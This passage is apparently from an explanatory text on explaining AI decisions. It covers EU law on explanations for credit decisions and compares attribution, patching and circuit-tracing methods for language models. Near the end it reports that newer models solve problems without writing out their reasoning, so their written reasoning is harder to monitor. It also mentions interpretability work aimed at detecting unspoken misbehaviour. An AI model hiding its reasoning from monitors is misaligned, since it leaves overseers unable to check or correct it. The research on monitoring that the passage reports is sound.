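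It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postpones the main obligations for high-risk uses, such as lending, until 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the postponement does not expressly cover it. But the postponed sections contain the rules on which systems count as high-risk, and a bank could argue that the right has no effect without them.

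For now, the GDPR is therefore the safer basis for a claim. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, in a separate omnibus law. As of July 2026, the EU had not adopted them, and governments disagreed about their content (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

None of these rules prescribes a technique, so a bank may use attributions, but attributions can meet only part of the requirement. A list of contributions can help the applicant find an error. If it shows that a default she never had lowered her score by 30 points, she knows what to contest. For this, the list has to describe the network that rejected her, and the bank has to state in plain words whom it compared her with. Neither an average over 25 retrained models nor a simplified substitute for the network describes the procedure "actually applied".

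The list doesn't show her what would have led to a different result, which is the kind of information the court suggested. The bank can easily find this out by rerunning the network with changed data, and could give it to her along with the list. She would still have to trust the bank, since she can't tell a false explanation from a true one. According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), a bank that claims the details are a trade secret must inform an authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. An authority with access to the network could check the explanations by rerunning it.

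## How are single outputs of large language models explained?

A credit network returns one score, so the bank and the applicant know which number needs explaining. If the bank's chatbot answers the applicant's complaint with a letter of 200 tokens, no single number represents the whole letter. A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, chooses one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The letter is therefore the result of 200 predictions, each of which depends on the text before it.

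### Which output to explain

The simplest output to explain is a single token. Its logit replaces the class score, so the gradient methods from earlier sections apply. However, someone has to choose which token to explain. In "we refused your application because of your income", the word "income" gives the reason, while an explanation of "of" would mostly show that "of" often follows "because". Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that a generated text needs a separate attribution for each of its tokens.

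Tokens late in an output are harder to explain because they depend on the earlier output as well as the prompt. If the model writes out the steps of a sum, the attribution for the final answer may point to the last step instead of the question. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) presents a method that links each generated token to the tokens before it and follows these links back to the prompt.

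Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, explain a whole response at once. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the importance of a prompt token is

A = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown)]

When a token is "unknown", the method averages the model's probability of the answer over all tokens that could take its place, weighted by how likely each is given the rest of the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.9. If "France" has a probability of 0.1 given the rest of the prompt, and no other word in its place would lead to "Paris", the average is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Dividing 0.9 by 0.09 gives 10, and the score for "France" is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. The method needs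 only the model's probabilities, but it must average over the entire vocabulary, and the researchers tried it on only seven prompts.

Many commercial models return text without probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such models that uses whole sentences as features, which are easier to interpret than tokens. The researchers train one network to score how well prompt sentences and response sentences fit together, and a second to select the prompt sentences that matter most for a chosen part of the response. But both networks learn mainly from pairs of prompts and responses, so they may select a sentence that often accompanies such an answer even if it had no effect on this one. The researchers describe the method as observational, not causal.

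### One score per token

A token's embedding may contain several thousand numbers, and the gradient has one slope for each of them, which is too many to read for every token. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes two common ways to reduce these slopes to a single score per token. One takes the length of the gradient vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. The other, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products.

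The two can rank words differently. In this example, each embedding has only three entries.

| | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (0.5, −1, 2) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) | 0.45 | 0.0 |
| Token B | (1, 0, 2) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.37 | 0.5 |

The output is more sensitive to token A, but token B gets more credit. The length is never negative, so it can't show whether a token counts for or against the output. Integrated Gradients also gives each token one score, using the same kind of sum but with average slopes and the distance from a baseline.

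Attention weights seem to be an easy way to find the most relevant words, since a transformer already computes how much each position draws on every other. Bastings and Filippova argue against this use because attention weights describe a single step of the computation, and by then each position may already contain information from other words. A gradient covers the whole computation from input to output. Their argument is good in principle, but in the tests below, attention often does better than the gradient.

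### Removing a word changes the sentence

To check whether a word mattered, we can remove it and rerun the model. Deleting "not" from "The film was not bad" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, but deleting "bad" leaves a fragment. The output may then change because the input is strange, as with the greyed-out photographs in the ROAR experiments. Bastings and Filippova give the same warning for text.

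Researchers avoid the gap in several ways, each of which uses a different baseline. They can set the embedding to zero, which keeps the sentence the same length but inserts a vector that may not correspond to any word. They can also insert words from other texts, or average over likely replacements, as Shilpika and colleagues do.

### Layer-wise target propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new method, LTP, and compares it with eight existing ones. LTP starts from the direction that raises the chosen token's score and passes it back to the embeddings in one backward pass.

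LTP differs from most earlier methods in how it treats products. A transformer often multiplies a signal that carries content by one that controls how much of the content gets through, such as an attention proportion. Freezing the attention proportions, as in the section on unwrapping, gives all the credit for the product to the content, while LTP splits the credit equally between the two signals. The equal split is a compromise, because in the researchers' trials attributions to words were best with 50–70% of the credit on content, but attributions to internal components were best with about 20%.

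The main test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on three tasks: completing a factual statement, answering a question about a paragraph, and judging the sentiment of a film review. Deletion and insertion tests on the tokens measured the probability of the correct next token, with the embeddings of missing tokens set to zero. The table shows the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better.

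| Method | Factual recall | Reading comprehension | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, average | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

In reading comprehension, one short passage usually contains the answer, and average attention finds it almost as well as LTP. Jantsch and colleagues report that every competing method performs much worse on film reviews, where many words express the opinion, and they attribute LTP's robustness to its inclusion of the control signals.

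Part of the fall occurred simply because the words in a review often express the same opinion, so removing random words hardly changed the prediction. When no small group of words is necessary, even a perfect ranking can't make the probability fall quickly, which limits the score. LTP's score also fell by more than half between reading comprehension and sentiment, but it still led the other methods by a large margin on the reviews.

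The raw gradient did no better than random on two of the three tasks. As with pixels, though, removing words is a larger change than the gradient is meant to describe. A weakness of LTP is that its attributions don't add up to the token's score. The reported normalised gap between their sum and the score is 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input, where 0 would mean completeness.

### Home advantage

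Methods typically do best in tests run by their own developers. LTP had the best total on all three tasks in its developers' test, and the graph method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* won all 40 of its faithfulness comparisons on two sets of questions. Such results need not be dishonest, but researchers choose the tests and usually know best how to tune their own method.

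Pramanik and colleagues also built the data set on which their method, HETA, does best. HETA combines three measurements: how attention carries information to the target token, how strongly the output curves around each embedding, and how much the prediction changes when a word is masked. The curvature is meant to catch words whose gradient is zero although a larger change to them would affect the output. To test HETA, the researchers joined a passage from a story to a passage from a science text and asked a question that only the science text answers. The score rises with attribution on the relevant science words and falls with attribution on the story. With one Llama model, HETA scored 5.10 and Integrated Gradients scored −0.28.

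These numbers are hard to interpret. Under the paper's definition, the attributions in each paragraph sum to 1 and HETA's are never negative, so its score should not exceed 1. The published score does, so the figures must use some other scale. In addition, two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, chose the relevant words, so the test measures agreement with their choices, not faithfulness.

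### The verdict depends on how words are removed

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had less reason to favor any one attribution method, because their paper, *ICE*, proposes a test of such methods. The test keeps the 20% of tokens that a method ranks highest and removes the rest in two ways, by deleting them (deletion) and by replacing them with words from other examples (infill). It then does the same with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these random sets that the method's tokens beat.

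In the paper's example, a model scores "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" 0.78 for positive sentiment and an empty text 0.50. The attribution method picks "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72, so these two words preserve (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the signal. With infill, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and the score is 0.61, so they preserve only 39%. The win rate falls from 92% to 68%, although neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

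Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradients as explanations for seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. They counted a win rate of at least 55% as evidence of faithfulness. For attention, switching between deletion and infill changed whether 5 of the 28 results met that threshold.

The largest gap between deletion and infill came from a Llama 3.2 model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with infill, while the gradient had 83.7% and 83.4%. A researcher would have slightly preferred attention using only deletion but rejected it using only infill. For a Qwen model on the same task, attention scored about 77% with either method.

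Which edit is stricter varies. Deletion usually gave the higher win rate on short texts, but most models showed the opposite pattern on long film reviews, probably because deleting four-fifths of a review leaves a badly damaged text. Infill keeps the length, but the new words can introduce their own signals. The researchers recommend reporting results for both edits. Agreement between two unnatural edits doesn't prove faithfulness, but it is much better evidence than either edit alone.

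The random sets also show how poor some explanations are. With deletion, 18 of 56 win rates were below 50%, and 14 of these were for the gradient, which in some cases ranked words like "a" above "gorgeous". Several of the 18 were too close to 50% to call worse than random, but they still give no reason to trust the explanation. In a separate check on three models, win rates had no detectable correlation with how well the chosen words matched those people had marked as relevant, so a sensible-looking highlight is little evidence that an explanation is good.

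### From words to components

The explanations so far relate an output only to the input. Researchers with access to a model can also ask which internal components, such as attention heads (parallel units that move information between tokens), produced the output.

Activation patching is the direct way to explain a single output. We run the model on a prompt, replace one component's output with its value from another prompt, and record how the score changes. This measures the component's real effect on the score, but it takes one extra run per component, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 attention heads and far more hidden units.

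Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from a gradient. If a component's value is a in the first run and a′ in the second, then

change in score ≈ (a′ − a) × ∂score/∂a

One backward pass provides the slopes for all components. The toy network with two hidden units shows how the estimate can fail. At the input (3, 2), the weighted sum inside the unit h₂ is 1. At (1, 1), it is −2. The slope of the score at (3, 2) with respect to this sum is 5, so the formula predicts that patching in −2 changes the score by 5 × (−3) = −15. The score actually falls by 5, from 17 to 12, because the ReLU stops the unit's output from falling below zero. If we instead patch the value 1 into the run on (1, 1), the formula predicts no change because the slope there is zero, but the score rises by 5.

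Jantsch and colleagues used LTP for the same purpose and compared it with exact patching. The model had to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another by naming the right person. The two methods' lists of the 20 most important heads had 14 in common, and their scores had a correlation of 0.80. The rank correlation over all 1,024 heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order hardly matters. On reading comprehension, LTP took 129 seconds, while activation patching took 5,371.

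A second test kept only the top-ranked components. On factual recall, LTP scored 123.5 and attribution patching 81.4. A score above 100 means that the reduced model gave the correct token a higher probability than the full model did, because components that lowered this probability had been removed. Such a result identifies components that support the answer, but does not faithfully describe how the full model arrived at its probability. On the task with the names, LTP scored 86.9, less than the 92.9 from ranking the attention heads by how active they were.

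### A graph of one prompt

A list of important attention heads shows where a computation happened, but not what information it involved. Examining individual hidden units often doesn't reveal this either, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) therefore traces the computation through a substitute model whose parts are easier to interpret.

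The substitute replaces the model's ordinary hidden layers and keeps its attention layers. Its main part is a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the output of the hidden layers while only a few of its units are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million units, of which an average of 235 were active for each token. The researchers label a unit by reading the texts that activate it. (The papers call these units "features", which has nothing to do with features of the input.)

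For a single prompt, they freeze the attention proportions and normalisation divisors at the values from the original model. They also add error terms that make up the difference wherever the transcoder's output is wrong, so that on this prompt the substitute gives exactly the original output. Between the transcoder's units, everything is now linear. The researchers draw an arrow from one unit to a later one with the strength

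(activation of the first unit) × (slope of the second unit's input with respect to it)

This method applies gradient times input to internal units. Because the connections are linear, the values of the arrows into a unit add up to its total input. The result is an attribution graph, which may have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A program removes the weak parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar units by hand.

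### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or through a memorised direct link from Dallas to Austin.

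The attribution graph contained two routes from Dallas to "Austin". In one, units for Dallas activated units for Texas, and units for "capital" activated units that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas units and the capital-naming units promoted "Austin". The other route was more direct.

The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested whether it also held for the original model. They suppressed one group of units at a time by pushing its activity below zero. Suppressing the Dallas units weakened the Texas units but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the units for naming a capital made the model answer with something that was not a capital.

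In a further test, researchers replaced the Texas units with the California units from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that a representation of the state affects the answer. Token attribution could not have shown this, since "Texas" doesn't occur in the original prompt.

### What the substitute leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model computes. Using the same method, Ameisen and colleagues found that their best substitute for a small 18-layer model, without error terms, chose the same next token as the original for 50% of the test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because they had excluded tokens that the original predicted with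 more than 80% confidence. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The error terms hide these mistakes without explaining them. In one of the paper's example graphs, 39% of the influence on the output came from error terms. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling, the part of the graph that dealt with the request consisted almost entirely of error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

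Freezing attention also leaves part of the model's computation unexplained. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because information flowed from the correct option, "1945". It did not show the most important step, which is how the model identified that option as correct.

Labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first labeled some units as representing sums that end in 5, when the units actually responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. The researchers discovered this because they could test every pair of two-digit numbers, but nobody can check a label such as "harmful request" that thoroughly.

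Finally, the substitute can reach the right answer by a different mechanism than the original. When the researchers changed a unit's activity, the effects in the two models were fairly similar one layer later but grew less similar over further layers.

### Newer assessments

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much closer agreement. Its substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original in 98.7% of cases. The study used 50 prompts for each stage of a memory task, so this figure isn't comparable with the 50% on varied and uncertain text. The paper found no circuit for extracting information in that model, and concludes that flaws in the substitute can't be the reason. This conclusion is too strong, because two models can choose the same token through different computations.

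Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether transcoders are needed. In 13 publicly available transcoders, they found that many units were near-copies of single hidden units in the original model. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these near-copies accounted for 58% of all activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were rare in early layers.

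When the researchers trained a transcoder with about 32,000 units twice, only 9,800 units had a close match in the second run, and 7,600 of those were near-copies. An explanation may therefore use units that another training run would not produce, much as the top reason a bank gives a rejected applicant could change when it retrains its network. Groups of units with the same meaning might still reappear, so a step such as "Texas" could remain in the explanation even if the individual units behind it change.

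As an alternative to transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active of the model's own hidden units for each token and trained a small linear correction. This preserved the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the layers' internal outputs less accurately. The units' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder units. But transcoders were much better at representing narrow concepts. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder unit responded most strongly to a text containing the phrase. With hidden units, this happened for almost none of the phrases.

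The teams that developed these methods have since changed direction. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic. Anthropic's team now concentrates on uses such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of particular incidents.

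### The model's own account

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, the chain of thought, is also an instance-based explanation, and the easiest to read. For the Dallas prompt, a model might write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

Rezaee and colleagues object that asking a model to explain itself is circular, because the explanation comes from the same process that we want to check. The objection applies most clearly to explanations written after the answer, because they can't have influenced it. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it, because the reasoning is part of the model's input when it computes the answer. We can test for this influence by removing or changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

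In a preliminary study, Basu and Chakraborty extended ICE to written reasoning, using 120 combinations of ten models, six reasoning tasks and two measures. The reasoning often passed an older test of faithfulness because removing steps had a large effect. For a Qwen model on school mathematics, that effect was 0.97, and the pass mark was 0.5. But removing the steps had a larger effect than random removals of the same size only 42% of the time, so the high score did not show that these particular steps mattered. The two tests disagreed in 53 of the 120 cases, and in 49 of those the reasoning passed only the older test. A low percentage in the comparison with random removals doesn't prove that the model didn't use the reasoning, since several steps may contain the same information.

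Written reasoning can also be true but incomplete. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, a reader has less reason to assume that the written reasoning includes the decisive step.

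### How far each approach opens the box

The table compares the approaches on the Dallas prompt.

| Approach | Access required | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token attribution with gradients | Weights | "Dallas" and "capital" mattered | Any step between them and "Austin" |
| Activation patching | Internal values | Which heads and hidden units changed the answer | What those components represent |
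| Attribution graph | Internal values and a trained substitute | A step through "Texas", next to a shortcut | Why attention went where it did, and whatever the error terms contain |
| Written reasoning | The text | A readable argument through Texas | Whether the model used that argument |

The graph reveals the most about the model's internal computation, but it also depends the most on human judgement, including how to label and group the units. Patching gives results that are harder to read, but it measures effects in the original model. In practice, researchers use the two together. Swapping Texas for California was convincing because it changed the original model's answer.

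Someone who can only chat with a model has fewer options. She can read its reasoning and rerun the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". If the answer changes to "Sacramento", she knows the city matters. But a model that had memorised a direct link from each city to its state capital would give the same answers.
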